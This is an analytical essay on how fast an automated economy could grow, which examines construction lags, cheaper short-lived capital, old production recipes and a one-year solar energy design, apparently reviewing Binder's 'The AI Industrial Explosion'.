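Suppose an industry starts one plant a month and each takes 24 months to build. It has 24 sites under way and opens 12 plants a year. If each build took only 8 months, the industry would have 8 sites under way and still open 12 plants a year. Each site would use steel and machinery three times as fast, but with a third as many sites, the industry's total use would stay the same. To open 24 plants a year, the industry would have to start two a month, which takes twice as much steel and machinery however long each build lasts.

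The number of plants that builders can start therefore depends on how much existing plants produce, and so on the payback time, P. Shortening the construction lag, L, leaves less capital in unfinished plants. If builders commit inputs evenly, an average site is half complete, so 24 sites hold 12 plants' worth of inputs and 8 sites hold 4. An industry with constant output would free those eight plants' worth of inputs once, but a growing industry would gain repeatedly, because it would otherwise have to keep enlarging its stock of unfinished plants.

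### Ways to shorten a build

A site that operates 40 hours a week is empty for the other 128. Working at all hours could make hands-on tasks up to 4.2 times as fast, or 2.8 times if the site already operates 60 hours a week. Vernon, in *Rapid Construction Techniques*, observes that houses under construction rarely have workers in them, because crews go home at night or the next trade can't come yet. A robot could work nearly all the time and switch from carpentry to plumbing as soon as one job ended, which would remove the empty nights and some of the waiting between trades. Even so, Vernon doubts that building a house in under three hours would be economical, and a house needs far less heavy equipment than a steelworks.

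Prefabrication shortens a build by letting workshop and site work happen at the same time. Suppose foundations take three months and crews then spend four months assembling pipework on site. If a workshop assembles the pipework while the foundations go in, crews might need only one month to lift the sections into place and connect them. The build then takes four months instead of seven, although the amount of work is about the same. The sections have to fit when they arrive, so the design must be finished earlier than it would be if crews cut the pipework on site.

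Prefabrication works best when builders repeat a design. An industry white paper published by World Oil claims that oil and gas companies can cut completion times by 15 to 40% by repeating standard plants, but only after several years of practice. That would shorten a 24-month build to about 14 to 20 months. Because this is an industry claim about what companies can achieve, it is better evidence that repetition saves time than of how much time it saves.

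Site conditions also limit how much repetition can shorten a build. Bahr and Laszig (2021), in *Productivity Development in the Construction Industry and Human Capital*, attribute the slow automation of construction partly to one-off structures and to changing weather, soil and logistics. An industry that built the same plant a thousand times would avoid one-off designs, but these conditions would still vary from site to site.

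Starting construction before the design is finished can shorten the time from the decision to build a plant to its opening. If a design takes eight months and builders break ground after four, the plant can open up to four months sooner. But this doesn't shorten the construction lag, which runs from groundbreaking to opening, and any delays from the unfinished design lengthen it. An industry that mostly repeats old designs would also gain little from the overlap, because it has little design work left to do.

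Adding crews speeds up a build until they obstruct each other too much. If each extra crew on a site lowers every crew's output by 5% of its normal level, five crews do the work of four, and ten do the work of five and a half. Fifteen do the work of only four and a half, so the last five crews slow the build. Going from five crews to ten doubles the labour but raises speed by less than 40%. Robots could reduce the crowding by being smaller or better coordinated, though cranes would still need room to swing.

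### A 24-month schedule

How far these methods can shorten a build depends on what fills its schedule. Consider an invented plant that takes 24 months, with every item below on the critical path:

| Part of the schedule | Original months | Change | Months left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 12 | Builder removes 80% | 2.4 |
| Rework | 2 | Builder removes half | 1.0 |
| Hands-on work | 7 | Crews work 168 hours a week instead of 40 | 1.7 |
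| Physical processes | 3 | None | 3.0 |
| Total | 24 | | 8.1 |

The 12 months of waiting are an assumption, since studies of wasted working hours do not show how much of the critical path is idle. The example also assumes that the remaining month of rework is mostly spent waiting for replacement parts. If longer hours sped up the rework too, the build would take 7.3 months.

Cutting the waiting saves 9.6 months, almost twice as much as working longer hours. If the builder removed only half the waiting, the plant would take nearly 12 months. If all 12 months of waiting remained, it would take almost 18 months, even with crews on site day and night.

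Physical processes take up an eighth of the original schedule but over a third of the shortened one. Concrete takes time to harden because the cement has to react with water, and a furnace's heat-resistant lining cracks unless it dries and warms up slowly. These processes already continue overnight, so longer working hours don't speed them up. Even if robots did all the hands-on work instantly, the plant would still take 6.4 months to build.

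Part of these three months can be avoided. Precast concrete takes about two weeks to cure, but it can cure at the factory while crews prepare the site. Commissioning is harder to move off site. In *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, Coleman thinks AI could do a fab's engineering work 100 to 1,000 times as fast as people do. The fab's lithography machines would still take months to install, and would then need testing and calibration.

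*The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests that robot crews working around the clock could build large industrial structures in three to six months. The invented plant would take 4.7 months if its builder eliminated all waiting and rework, so finishing in the lower half of that range would also require shortening the physical processes. Three months may be realistic for an assembly hall but seems optimistic for a plant full of furnaces.

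### An economy that always builds at record speed

Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how faster construction would affect the whole economy. Its model with a separate lag for each industry assumes record building times everywhere and no regulatory delays. In this scenario, robot crews work around the clock and prefabricate as much as they can, but some processes still take a minimum time, such as curing concrete, conditioning catalysts and raising a new fab's share of working chips.

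The scenario also shortens delays other than construction. Nineteen industries, including metals, chemicals, chips and electric power, need a commissioning period after construction, and AI cuts it to about a third of its present length. Most factories now take one to three weeks to turn inputs into finished goods, and AI cuts this to a third as well. Farming and forestry speed up by only 20%, because crops and trees need time to grow. The scenario assigns no separate lag to robots and computing, which is generous, but they make up only about 2% of output in the fastest-growing mix.

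The resulting growth rate of 0.68 a year means doubling in just over 12 months, compared with about 10.5 months without any lags. With the lags of large American projects and three months for equipment, the simpler two-lag model would give a growth rate of about 0.55 and a doubling time of about 15 months. Moving from ordinary American construction to record speed everywhere would therefore shorten the doubling time by about three months, or a fifth. All three doubling times leave out the rising cost of mining and fuel.

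That is a modest gain for such a large increase in building speed. So Binder's claim that the economy would double in well under two years, even with construction delays, does not depend on building at record speed.

### Whether records can become averages

The record-speed scenario applies the fastest demonstrated build times to every site at once. Tesla's factory in Shanghai shows that a short build is physically possible, but some of what makes a record build fast cannot spread to every site. If a favoured project gets the last free crane or moves to the front of a supplier's queue, other projects have to wait. But sites can copy better methods without slowing each other down.

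Firms do seem to differ in their methods. Pacheco-De-Almeida, Hawk and Yeung (2008) found in *Speed and Tobin's Q* that some oil and gas companies complete their investments much faster than others. When the speed came from a company's own capabilities, being one month (about 5%) faster than the industry norm raised its market value by $214 million on average. Slower companies had a strong incentive to catch up but hadn't, which suggests the skills are hard to copy from outside.

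Good practice may be especially hard to spread in construction. Bahr and Laszig point out that most construction firms are small or medium-sized, and that such firms tend to score lower on surveys of management quality. The surveys covered manufacturers, so applying them to builders is partly a guess. But if management is the main obstacle, AI could remove much of that obstacle, because a company can use the same planning software on every site but can't put its best project manager on all of them.

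Builds also tend to take longer than planned. *Maintaining capital discipline in the rush to net-zero energy systems* (Greig, Techau and colleagues, 2025) compared planned and actual schedules for 401 clean-energy and industrial projects. On average, projects took 1.51 times as long as their owners expected when they committed the money, or 1.39 times as long for projects completed since 2000. The sample leaves out projects that never opened, so the full record is probably worse.

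If the shortened 8-month build overran by 39%, it would take about 11 months. This may be too pessimistic, since part of any overrun comes from an optimistic plan rather than slow work. Companies that had built the same plant many times would better predict how long the next one should take. Solar farms, which combine standard designs with modular equipment, came closest to their planned schedules.

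Average construction speed could plausibly approach the record after many repetitions, though probably not during the first few doublings.

### The cost of haste

Project planners often draw the cost of a build against its duration as a U-shaped curve. A very slow build is expensive because the owner pays for site offices, hired cranes and interest every month, and a very fast one because of overtime, crowded crews and air freight. The plant costs least at some duration in between, and speeding up a build that takes longer than this saves money.

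Most real projects seem to be built more slowly than would minimize their cost. *Time compression (dis)economies* (Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida, 2018) estimated how costs varied with speed in 459 oil and gas projects worldwide between 1997 and 2010. Finishing a month sooner would have cut the cost of an average project by $6.3 million. About 88% of the projects would have cost less if built faster, and the rest would have cost more.

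These results are encouraging for small accelerations, but cutting a build from 24 months to 8 might not save sixteen times $6.3 million, because a cut that large could take a project past its cheapest duration, where shortening it further raises costs. Good management may also explain why some companies build both faster and more cheaply. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida find that companies with more experienced managers benefit more from going faster, so ordering an inexperienced company to hurry might not save anything.

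How a company speeds up a build also matters. *Full Steam Ahead* (2026), by the law firm Clyde & Co, warns against a "speed over everything" attitude in contracts where one company designs, equips and builds a plant. Such projects typically try to go faster by adding workers, extending hours or changing milestones. The warning is legal advice and includes no cost data, but extra workers and longer hours don't speed up a project that is waiting for a part such as a valve.

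Greig and colleagues also interviewed 20 senior energy executives, drawn from one author's professional network, about the rush to build clean energy while subsidies last. They conclude that haste may lead to less accurate estimates, more delays and some outright failures. The executives were mainly concerned about companies that cut short the preparation before committing money. An industry that repeats proven designs has already done most of this preparation, so it would gain little from cutting it short and would put large amounts of capital at risk.

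Owners will pay for speed when time is valuable enough. Duke University's *Not Your Grandfather's Data Center* reports estimates from a speaker at the construction company Bechtel that a one-gigawatt AI data centre earns $29 million a day, and that opening six months earlier or later can change its revenue by over $2 billion. Six months at $29 million a day would be more than $5 billion, so the lower figure may allow for a gradual start. Bechtel sells construction, so it may have an interest in high estimates, and revenue isn't profit, but even a fraction of these sums would pay for a lot of overtime.

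In an economy that doubled every year or so, ordinary factories would be in a similar position. A $100 million plant with a one-year payback produces about $8.3 million of new capital a month. At today's interest rates of around 5% a year, tying up $100 million for an extra month costs about $0.4 million. Owners would be willing to pay roughly twenty times as much to open a month sooner, so they would accept methods that now look wasteful.

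### What a shorter lag gains

If builders commit inputs evenly, the construction lag is 12 months for the 24-month build and 4 months for the 8-month build. The lag equation gives the following doubling times, again assuming full reinvestment and no wear. The last column shows how much more a plant could cost, machinery included, before the extra expense cancelled the gain from building it faster.

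| Payback time P | Doubling time, 12-month lag | Doubling time, 4-month lag | Increase in growth rate | Break-even rise in plant cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 23.6 months | 19.2 months | 23% | 26% |
| 1 year | 14.7 months | 10.8 months | 36% | 46% |
| 6 months | 9.8 months | 6.4 months | 52% | 77% |
| 0.1 year | 4.8 months | 2.5 months | 90% | 220% |

Cutting construction time from 12 months to four raises the growth rate by less than a quarter with a two-year payback, but nearly doubles it with a payback of a tenth of a year (about five weeks). The gain is larger with the shorter payback because more capital is tied up in unfinished plants. With a one-year payback, unfinished plants hold 76% as much capital as working ones when construction takes 12 months, and 29% when it takes four. With a five-week payback, they hold 4.7 times as much as working plants when construction takes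 12 months, and twice as much when it takes four.

The lag could be longer than four months even if the plant took eight months to build. If all three months of physical processes came at the end, every input would have to wait through them, and the lag would be about five and a half months. The doubling time would then be 11.6 months with a one-year payback and 3.0 months with a payback of a tenth of a year.

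Building faster is clearly worthwhile at any of these payback times if it raises costs only slightly. With a one-year payback, the doubling time would be 12.5 months even if plants cost 20% more, about two months shorter than with slow construction. If they cost 50% more, growth would be slightly slower than with slow construction. With a payback of a tenth of a year, plants could cost three times as much and the industry would still grow faster by building them in 8 months instead of 24.

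## Cheaper, shorter-lived plants built with known methods

In an economy that doubled every year, opening plants sooner would be worth a lot of money, and different kinds of plants would make sense. Today's durable, labour-saving machinery suits an economy where workers are expensive and borrowing is cheap. With robots doing the work, labour would be cheap and tying up capital would be very expensive. Binder therefore considers a doubling time of about a year conservative.

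Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year using the best existing or past methods, compared with 0.68 for the methods American firms used in 2017. Both figures assume record construction speeds.

### Why long life loses its value

An economy that doubles every year is 32 times as large after five years. A machine that lasts 30 years would therefore do five-sixths of its work after those first five years, when it had already become a negligible part of the stock.

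Suppose an industry can choose between two machines that produce the same amount. One costs $100,000 and lasts 30 years, and the other costs $60,000 and lasts eight. The industry's yearly spending covers both replacing old machines and enlarging the stock.

| | Durable machine | Cheap machine |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $100,000 | $60,000 |
| Life | 30 years | 8 years |
| Share of new machines that replace old ones, at 5% growth | 22% | 67% |
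| Share of new machines that replace old ones, at 70% growth | almost 0 | 0.4% |
| Yearly spending per machine in use, at 5% growth | $6,400 | $9,100 |
| Yearly spending per machine in use, at 70% growth | $70,000 | $42,200 |

At 5% annual growth, the cheap machine costs about 40% more to use than the longer-lived one, because two-thirds of the machines the industry builds only replace worn-out ones. At 70% growth, it costs about 40% less. The machines now wearing out were built eight years ago, when the industry was building 1/270 as many, so replacing them takes almost none of its output. The two machines cost the same to use at about 11% growth.

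A company that pays 5% or 70% interest gets the same yearly costs, so it would make the same choice even if it knew nothing about the economy's growth.

At 70% growth, the $60,000 machine would be worth buying even if it lasted only 16 months. But few real machines become 40% cheaper when their makers stop worrying about durability, and the gain depends mainly on how far the price falls.

### Leaving out what human staff need

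The base calculation leaves out consumer goods but still includes what companies buy for their own workers. A mining company may pay for its miners' lunches, office space for its managers and software for its payroll, none of which would be necessary if robots ran the mine.

Part 3 classifies every good and service in the input-output tables by whether automated industry would still need it. Most are easy to classify. For example, it removes office buildings but keeps warehouses. It assumes a 10% saving on things that machines need but that cost more because people use them, such as trucks with cabs or process buildings with locker rooms. It also removes part of companies' spending on lawyers, accountants and management, since an automated firm would still need audits and strategy but not employment law. Part 3 describes the fraction it removes as a crude estimate.

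These cuts raise the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 a year and shorten the doubling time from about 12 months to 9.5. The largest savings come from offices, both owned and rented. Binder is more confident in these cuts than in any of the other changes, which seems right, since removing offices takes much less guesswork than redesigning machines. But the cuts require nearly complete automation, because a mine that still needed a few people on every shift would keep its locker rooms and some of its cabs.

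### Raising average plants towards the best

According to official US statistics, a manufacturing plant at the 90th percentile of productivity in its industry produces roughly 50% more from the same inputs than an average plant. (The figure in Part 3's appendix works out closer to 42%.) AI managers might bring average plants closer to the 90th percentile.

They could not close the whole gap, because some of it comes from location, pricing and measurement errors. Bloom and colleagues (2019) attribute about a third of the differences to management, research, computing and workers' education. Part 3 assumes that AI could make up for all four. With a gap of 42%, this would raise output per unit of input by about 12%. Outside manufacturing, where the data are poorer, Part 3 assumes 10%.

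The benefit of copying better plants also depends on which inputs they save. If a good manager mainly gets more out of each worker, copying that manager's methods would hardly help an economy where labour is already cheap. Part 3 assumes that half of the gain saves only labour and half saves every input equally. The evidence for this split is indirect, because it comes from how plants change over time, not from differences between plants.

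Part 3 describes the effect on growth as modest. In the earlier two-industry economy, which makes only steel and machinery, for example, growth would rise from 40% to 44% a year if both industries needed 6% less of every input. Growth rises by a tenth because the saving applies to the steel used up in making machinery as well as to new and replacement capital.

One steelworks improved by much more. In *Small steps for workers, a giant leap for productivity*, Hendel and Spiegel (2013) followed a mini mill for almost 12 years. Its output doubled, although its capital was essentially fixed and its product did not change. The mill lost less time to stoppages, ran more production rounds in a given time and made more steel in each round. Investment and an incentive plan explain part of the gain, and Hendel and Spiegel attribute much of the rest to continual small experiments.

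This suggests that a plant's equipment doesn't fully determine its capacity, and that Part 3's 12% could be too low. But the evidence comes from one mill, whose output grew by only about 6% a year. AI could run experiments at many mills at once and share the results, which would probably speed up learning, though each trial would still take time. The reduction in stoppages also overlaps with the longer running hours that the base calculation already assumes.

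### Making capital cheaper and less durable

Part 3 estimates how much wear a cheaper design adds by assuming that companies already choose the designs that cost least at today's interest rate of about 5%. Suppose a company makes a $100,000 machine 1% cheaper by using thinner parts, which saves $50 a year in interest. The thinner parts must add about $50 a year in wear, or companies would already have switched to them. At a growth rate of 0.7 a year, the same change saves $700 a year and still adds only about $50 in wear.

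This reasoning applies only to small changes. To estimate the effect of larger ones, Part 3 assumes that wear rises as a power of the reduction in capital, and fits the curve to official depreciation rates. Extending such a curve too far gives absurd results. In a simple version, the optimum for a building that now wears out at 3% a year is to cut its cost by 63% and let it wear out at over 40% a year. The optimum for a machine that now wears out at 15% a year is one that costs a seventh as much and needs replacing about twice a year. Binder calls the unconstrained optimum "probably very unrealistic".

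Part 3 therefore also calculates growth with a limit on how far each type of capital can change, because foundations must still carry their load, power lines must carry their current, and furnace linings must withstand the heat. Computers might need a third less capital, while aircraft and ships could change very little. The AI model Claude estimated these limits by listing the main components of each good and judging which could be made more cheaply. No measurements of cheaper designs support the estimates. The total may be more reliable than the individual figures, because most goods have essential parts that cannot be made much cheaper.

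With these limits, less durable capital would add about 0.17 to the base growth rate of 0.68. About half of that comes from structures, and much of the rest from vehicles and machinery. Binder is unsure that industry could reach the limits, but thinks a uniform 10% reduction in capital is probably conservative. He considers this change less certain than either removing what people need or improving management.

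The true gain is somewhat smaller because much of measured depreciation is obsolescence rather than wear. A company that expects a better machine in ten years has little reason to buy one that lasts 30, so today's machines are already less durable than interest rates alone would justify. If obsolescence costs 5% a year, the machine that is 1% cheaper must add $100 a year in wear, not $50. The $700 saving still makes this worthwhile, but there is less room for large reductions.

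### Using more labour with each machine

Part 3 estimates that robots and computing could do a worker's job for about 8% of the present wage. At that price, using simpler machines and more labour would often make sense. A warehouse, for example, could replace conveyor belts with robots that carry boxes.

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily firms make such changes. If it is zero, every machine needs a fixed amount of labour, so cheap robots would not change how much labour firms use with each machine. If it is 1, firms keep spending the same share of their costs on labour, so they use twice as much of it when its price halves. Estimates for manufacturing plants are often around 0.5. At that value, firms would use about 3.5 times as much labour with each machine if the price of labour relative to machinery fell to 8% of its present level.

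In Part 3's central case, half of the industries cut their other capital per unit of output by more than half, and half more than double the capital they put into robots and computing. These are very large changes to infer from the available evidence. The elasticity estimates come from small differences in wages, but here the price of labour falls by 92%. With an elasticity of 0.3, firms would use about twice as much labour per machine, while with 0.7 they would use almost six times as much.

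The elasticity could also fall as firms used up the easy substitutions. Robots can replace conveyor belts, but no number of them can replace a blast furnace or a distillation column. On the other hand, the model leaves out ways of using labour to save materials, such as cutting parts more carefully or sorting scrap. Binder warns against taking these growth rates too seriously, and treats them as a sign that cheap labour could matter a lot.

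With all four changes, the growth rate is 1.28 a year under a cautious assumption about durability, which gives a doubling time of 6.5 months. If industry reaches the engineering limits, the rate is 1.41 a year and the doubling time is 5.9 months.

### Production recipes from 1947 to 2017

Old input-output tables provide more direct evidence on labour-intensive production, because they record what factories bought when labour was cheaper. A steel mill in 1947 might have employed fifty people where a modern one employs five, but needed less capital per tonne. If robots did the work, the older kind of mill could be the better choice.

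Part 3 uses American tables from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. It treats each year's economy as an island with its own production methods. The islands can trade goods that have changed little, such as aluminium and electricity, but must produce everything else locally. An aluminium smelter on the 1972 island therefore uses buildings, machinery and legal services from 1972. Only the 2017 island can make robots and computers, which it ships to the others. A computer program then finds the combination of methods that gives the fastest growth.

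Part 3 can compare goods from 97 of the 398 industries in the 2017 tables with at least some of the earlier years. The most reliable comparisons use physical units such as tonnes and kilowatt-hours. A second group also uses physical units, but the products have changed somewhat. The rest use the inflation-adjusted value of shipments, mostly to compare 1987 with 2017.

The fastest-growing combination takes most heavy industrial goods from the oldest tables, because capital per unit of output has since risen most in those industries. It takes most of its machinery from the 1987 tables and makes little use of those for 1972. Adding tables for 1967, 1977 and 1997 made practically no difference, and tables from other rich countries didn't add much either. Developing countries might have more labour-intensive methods that allow faster growth, but Binder could not find tables with enough detail.

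The next table combines the old recipes with the other changes. It uses the full set of recipes in place of the estimate for labour substitution, because the old tables already show what firms did when labour was cheaper. All the rates assume round-the-clock wartime staffing, full reinvestment and compressed construction lags.

| Production methods | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
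| 2017 methods | 0.68 | 12.2 months |
| 2017 methods without what human staff need | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
| 2017 methods with all four changes | 1.28–1.41 | 5.9–6.5 months |
| Old recipes compared in physical units, without what human staff need | 1.12 | 7.4 months |
| All comparable old recipes, with better management and less durable capital as well | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–4.9 months |

The rate of 1.12 is the best supported of those that go beyond the 2017 recipes. It is based on methods that factories once used at scale, combined with the change Binder is most confident in, and it requires no inflation adjustments or guesses about lighter machines.

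### Weak points in the old recipes

Inflation adjustments can make old recipes look better than they were. Suppose a lathe cost $50,000 in 1987 and a better one cost $100,000 in 2017, while the official price index for lathes rose by 50%. The new lathe then counts as 1.33 old ones. If it does the work of two, the calculation overstates the 1987 machine shop's useful output by 50%. Price indexes can also overstate improvements in quality, but these improvements are hard to measure, and understating them always favours the older recipe.

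The capital data are weaker for the early years too. For 1947, Part 3 combines the 1963 mix of buildings and equipment with coarser figures for each industry's total capital. American factories had also received little investment during the Depression and then been used heavily during the war, so much of their equipment was old and had a low book value but still produced a lot. This could make the 1947 methods seem to need less capital than they did. Part 3 also assumes that longer running hours would help every year's factories as much as those of 2017. If the older factories already ran for more hours than those of 2017, this overstates their potential gain.

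Some of the old methods depended on conditions that no longer exist. The 1947 island makes steel with ore from that year's iron mines, which was richer than the ore in American mines now. Older plants also had less equipment for cleaning smoke and waste water. An automated economy could leave out that equipment, but the lower cost would come from accepting more pollution, not from using labour in place of machines.

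Other assumptions make the combined rate too low. The islands can trade only a limited range of goods, and each plant uses a single year's methods, although an engineer who knew all five years' methods could mix them. For example, a modern control system might work well in a mill otherwise built to a 1947 design. These assumptions could offset part of the overstatement, though it is hard to say how much.

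### Savings that may enter twice

Part 3 argues that the effects of better management, removing what people need and using less durable capital can be combined without double counting because they alter different parts of the input-output tables. The arithmetic is consistent, but two changes to the tables can still represent the same saving in a real factory.

Running hours are the clearest example of something the calculation could count twice. The base calculation already assumes that every plant runs around the clock. But the best plants are better partly because their machines stand idle less often, as the mini mill's record shows. Estimates of the elasticity may also include extra running hours, since adding a night shift is one of the main ways to use more labour with each machine.

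Better management, less durable capital and more labour per machine together raise the growth rate from 0.88 to at least 1.28. If overlap between these effects removed half of that gain, the rate would be 1.08 and the economy would double in 7.7 months. Comparing old recipes in physical units, which relies on different evidence, gives a similar doubling time of 7.4 months. Seven to eight months therefore seems a better central estimate for known methods than less than five.

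### Fuel, saving and construction

None of these rates includes the rising cost of mining and fuel, which Part 3 does not recalculate for the new methods. In Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, growth fell by about 12% when mines and wells needed twice as much capital. The same percentage loss would lengthen the fastest doubling times from 4.5 to 4.9 months to between five and six months. Switching from fossil fuels to nuclear power, or to solar power with batteries, lowered Part 1's growth rate by about 40% at the costs projected for 2030. A loss that large would lengthen the fastest doubling times to between seven and nine months, although less durable solar panels could recover some of the lost growth.

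Consumption would also slow growth. With the moderate saving in Part 1's example, a maximum growth rate of 1.28 a year would fall to about 0.79, or a doubling every 10.6 months. The range of 1.69 to 1.84 would fall to 1.06 to 1.16, or a doubling every seven to eight months.

More efficient methods also make growth more sensitive to construction time. For the 2017 methods, the compressed lags slow growth about as much as a uniform lag of 2.6 months would. By the lag equation, adding three months to that lag would lengthen the doubling time by 14%, from 12.2 months to about 14. With the old recipes and a growth rate of 1.69 a year, the same three months would lengthen it by 28%, from 4.9 months to about 6.3. Doubling in under five months therefore requires builders to work at record speed almost everywhere.

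## New designs and doubling times of weeks

Known methods probably can't bring the doubling time much below five months, even at record construction speeds. Estimates of weeks or days depend on equipment that nobody has built, on comparisons with living things, or on costs continuing to fall through many more doublings. The most detailed of these estimates, in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power*, covers only energy.

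### Energy payback

The energy payback time of a power system is how long it takes to deliver as much energy as went into making it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and delivers 10 MJ a day, its energy payback time is ten days. An economy that ran on such panels would need at least 0.69 times as long, or about a week, to double, even if it used all of their energy to make more panels.

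Today's solar equipment is much slower. Binder calculates a payback time of about 1.6 years, so an economy that got all its energy from this equipment would take at least 13 months to double. By the same measure, steelworks can make the steel needed to replace themselves in only about 19 days, and machine-tool factories can replace their own machine tools in about a month. Energy is therefore a sensible place to look for faster growth.

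### A solar system that lasts one year

Most of the material in today's panels is there to keep them working outdoors for decades. Binder's design needs to last only a year, because in a fast-growing economy almost all equipment is young. The panel is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre, roughly a hundredth as much as a glass panel. Machines roll it out over the ground and fix it with steel staples. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a crystalline material that absorbs light so well that each layer can be half a thousandth of a millimetre thick.

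Averaged over day and night, a square metre of film delivers about 40 watts. Making it takes 4.1 MJ, so the film alone repays its energy in just over a day. Most of the payback time of a complete system comes from the equipment that stores and moves the power. These are the figures for a system that stores electricity for the night and sends it 1,000 km:

| Part of the system | Energy to make it, per watt delivered | Payback time |
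|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.15 MJ | 1.8 days |
| Cables, converters and transmission lines | 0.57 MJ | 6.6 days |
| Iron-air batteries | 0.17 MJ | 2.0 days |
| Total | 0.90 MJ | 10.4 days |

The payback time is 4.3 days if the factories are next to the panels and 28 days if they are 3,000 km away. A 1,000 km power line needs about 3 kg of aluminium for wire and 13 kg of steel for towers per kilowatt.

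Nearly all the improvement comes from using less material. The payback time of 10.4 days is based on today's energy use per kilogram. If every process reached its thermodynamic minimum, the payback time would be 3.4 days, but that is unrealistic. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum, and decades of engineering have barely improved on that.

Some of the technology is unproven. Perovskite cells of this type have reached 28% efficiency in the laboratory, and the design assumes 25% in the field. A catalyst in the batteries has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, though replacing it with a simpler one would reduce efficiency only slightly. Fast growth would limit the effect of early failures. If the system doubled every 16 days and the panels lasted only three months, just 2% of new panels would replace failed ones.

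The short life would be practical even after growth stopped, because replacing the whole system every year would take about 3% of its energy output, plus whatever energy the factories needed.

### Adding the factories

The 10.4 days leave out the energy needed to build the smelters and factories that make the system. In an economy growing at rate g, the average age of capital is 1/g, so faster growth leaves less time to spread the energy used to build a factory over its output. Binder measures that energy by a breakeven time, the time a plant must run before the energy in its products equals the energy used to build it.

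An aluminium smelting cell, for example, breaks even after about 16 days. The aluminium itself adds about three days to the system's payback time. At the growth rate calculated below, the average cell is only about 19 days old, so building the cells adds another two and a half days. Adding up all 36 processes in this way gives, with time in days,

P = 10.4 + 154g.

Since g is at most 1/P, the fastest possible growth rate is 0.054 a day, with P at 18.7 days and a doubling time of 13 days.

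Delays in making materials and building the factories raise the doubling time to 16 days. Binder had Claude estimate each plant's construction time. Most would take two to three weeks, and the hottest would take up to five because their heat-resistant linings must warm up slowly. These estimates look very optimistic compared with any real factory. Even Tesla's Shanghai factory took eight months to start trial production.

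The same equations can show how much the doubling time depends on construction times. The rows below for longer construction times assume that builders commit inputs evenly and that materials still take only a few days to process.

| Factories | Time to build each factory | Shortest doubling time for energy |
|---|---|---|
| New designs | None | 13 days |
| New designs | 2 to 5 weeks | 16 days |
| New designs | 8 months | about 39 days |
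| New designs | 28 months | about 3 months |
| Today's factories | None | 32 days |
| Today's factories | 8 months | about 2 months |

The last row also assumes that all the extra energy in Binder's 32-day case goes into factories. Slow construction or heavy factories would therefore rule out doubling every two or three weeks, but not every two or three months. The schedule would still be extraordinary, because if the new factories took eight months to build and energy output doubled every 39 days, builders would have about 70 plants under construction for every one in operation.

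### Dead time between steps

At these speeds, materials can spend more time between processes than in them. Suppose ore spends three weeks on a ship. An economy that doubles every year grows by 4% during the voyage. One that doubles every 16 days grows to 2.5 times its size, so the delay slows growth as much as if the ore had taken 2.5 times as much energy to mine and ship.

The physical processing is quick by comparison. In the 1,000 km design, the average unit of energy is used 2.4 days before the system starts producing power. Refining copper and nickel takes a week, but these metals account for only about 4% of the energy. Most of the energy is used a day or two before power production starts, and part of that wait is for sunrise, because panels finished at sunset produce nothing overnight.

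Binder therefore adds a delay to every link in the supply chain to cover loading, storage and transport. Materials pass through two or three links, so three days at each delays them by six to nine days. By the equations above, that would raise the doubling time from 16 days to about 19, and ten days per link would raise it to about 24. Binder finds that the doubling time stays under about a month even with twelve days per link.

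Binder expects most of these delays to fall below a day if factories are close together and planning is good. That may be possible between a wire mill and a cable factory. Raw materials are harder to deliver that quickly, because iron, copper and aluminium ores are rarely in the same place, and the sunniest land may be far from all of them.

### How much faster energy would speed up everything else

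The 16 days are a lower limit on the doubling time for one industry, and the whole economy could take much longer to double. If industry kept using today's methods, including fossil fuels, the tightest limit from any single industry in Binder's comparison would allow doubling every four weeks. In the same model, the whole economy would take over seven months to double, because each industry also needs the others' products.

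Part 4 also calculates what would happen if energy were free but nothing else changed. The growth rate would rise from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, shortening the doubling time from 7.2 months to 5.5, before counting construction lags. The solar design could not shorten it more than free energy would. For the whole economy to double every 16 days, the rest of industry would have to produce roughly ten times as much per unit of capital.

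Binder thinks that mining and smelting are unlikely to prevent doubling this fast, but that vehicles, robots and chips might. These products have long supply chains, and it is harder to calculate from basic physics how quickly factories could make them. The converters in the energy design already have to use ordinary silicon because crystals of silicon carbide, the better material, grow too slowly. Robots need far more complex chips than these converters do, and fabs that took three years to build would rule out doubling every month.

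Epoch AI has called for more engineering studies of this kind, and robots and chip factories seem the most useful subjects. A study of robots would have to list their motors, gears and chips, then work out how quickly light, short-lived plants could make them.

Materials and land would soon limit growth too. The world uses about 18 terawatts of power. If the new system supplied that much and kept doubling every 16 days, it would reach 100 terawatts in about six weeks. By then, its perovskite layers would need more iodine and caesium than current reserves contain. Binder suggests taking iodine from seawater and redesigning the panels to avoid caesium. After about four and a half months of doubling at this rate, the system would cover all the world's land.

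### Smaller machines

Small machines can work faster than large ones because their parts travel shorter distances. *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* applies this idea to an "Autofac", a 50 kg machine shop in a metal box one metre on each side. A robot about 30 cm tall runs a lathe, a milling machine and other tools that are a fifth of their usual size. The Autofac's inputs are electricity and a 60 kg package of steel castings, electronics and other parts.

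Feynman first estimates how long a machinist would take to build a full-size machine shop. He assumes that the price of the tools, minus the cost of their steel, is all labour, and gets about a year. A professional machinist thought this was about right. The robot works around the clock, so it is four times as fast, but its clumsiness doubles the time, which gives about six months at full size.

Shrinking every dimension of the shop to a fifth makes it five times as fast. Each part then has 1/125 of the volume. If the cutting tool moves at its usual speed but takes a cut a fifth as wide and a fifth as deep, it removes metal 1/25 as fast, so each part takes a fifth of the time to cut. The shop could then copy itself in about five weeks.

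However, some of a machinist's work, such as planning, inspecting parts and heat-treating steel, might not get faster at a smaller scale. If that work took up half the machinist's time, the miniature shop would take about 16 weeks.

Some equipment is also hard to miniaturise. Electric motors and the oven for hardening steel have to be larger relative to the rest of a small machine. Molten steel is a bigger problem because a small batch has more surface for its volume and cools faster. Feynman guesses that a practical batch is at least a cubic metre, enough for about 100 Autofacs. A mill that made five batches a day could supply 15,000 Autofacs. A system that made its own steel would therefore be far larger than a metal box, and miniaturisation would not speed up the mill as much as the other equipment.

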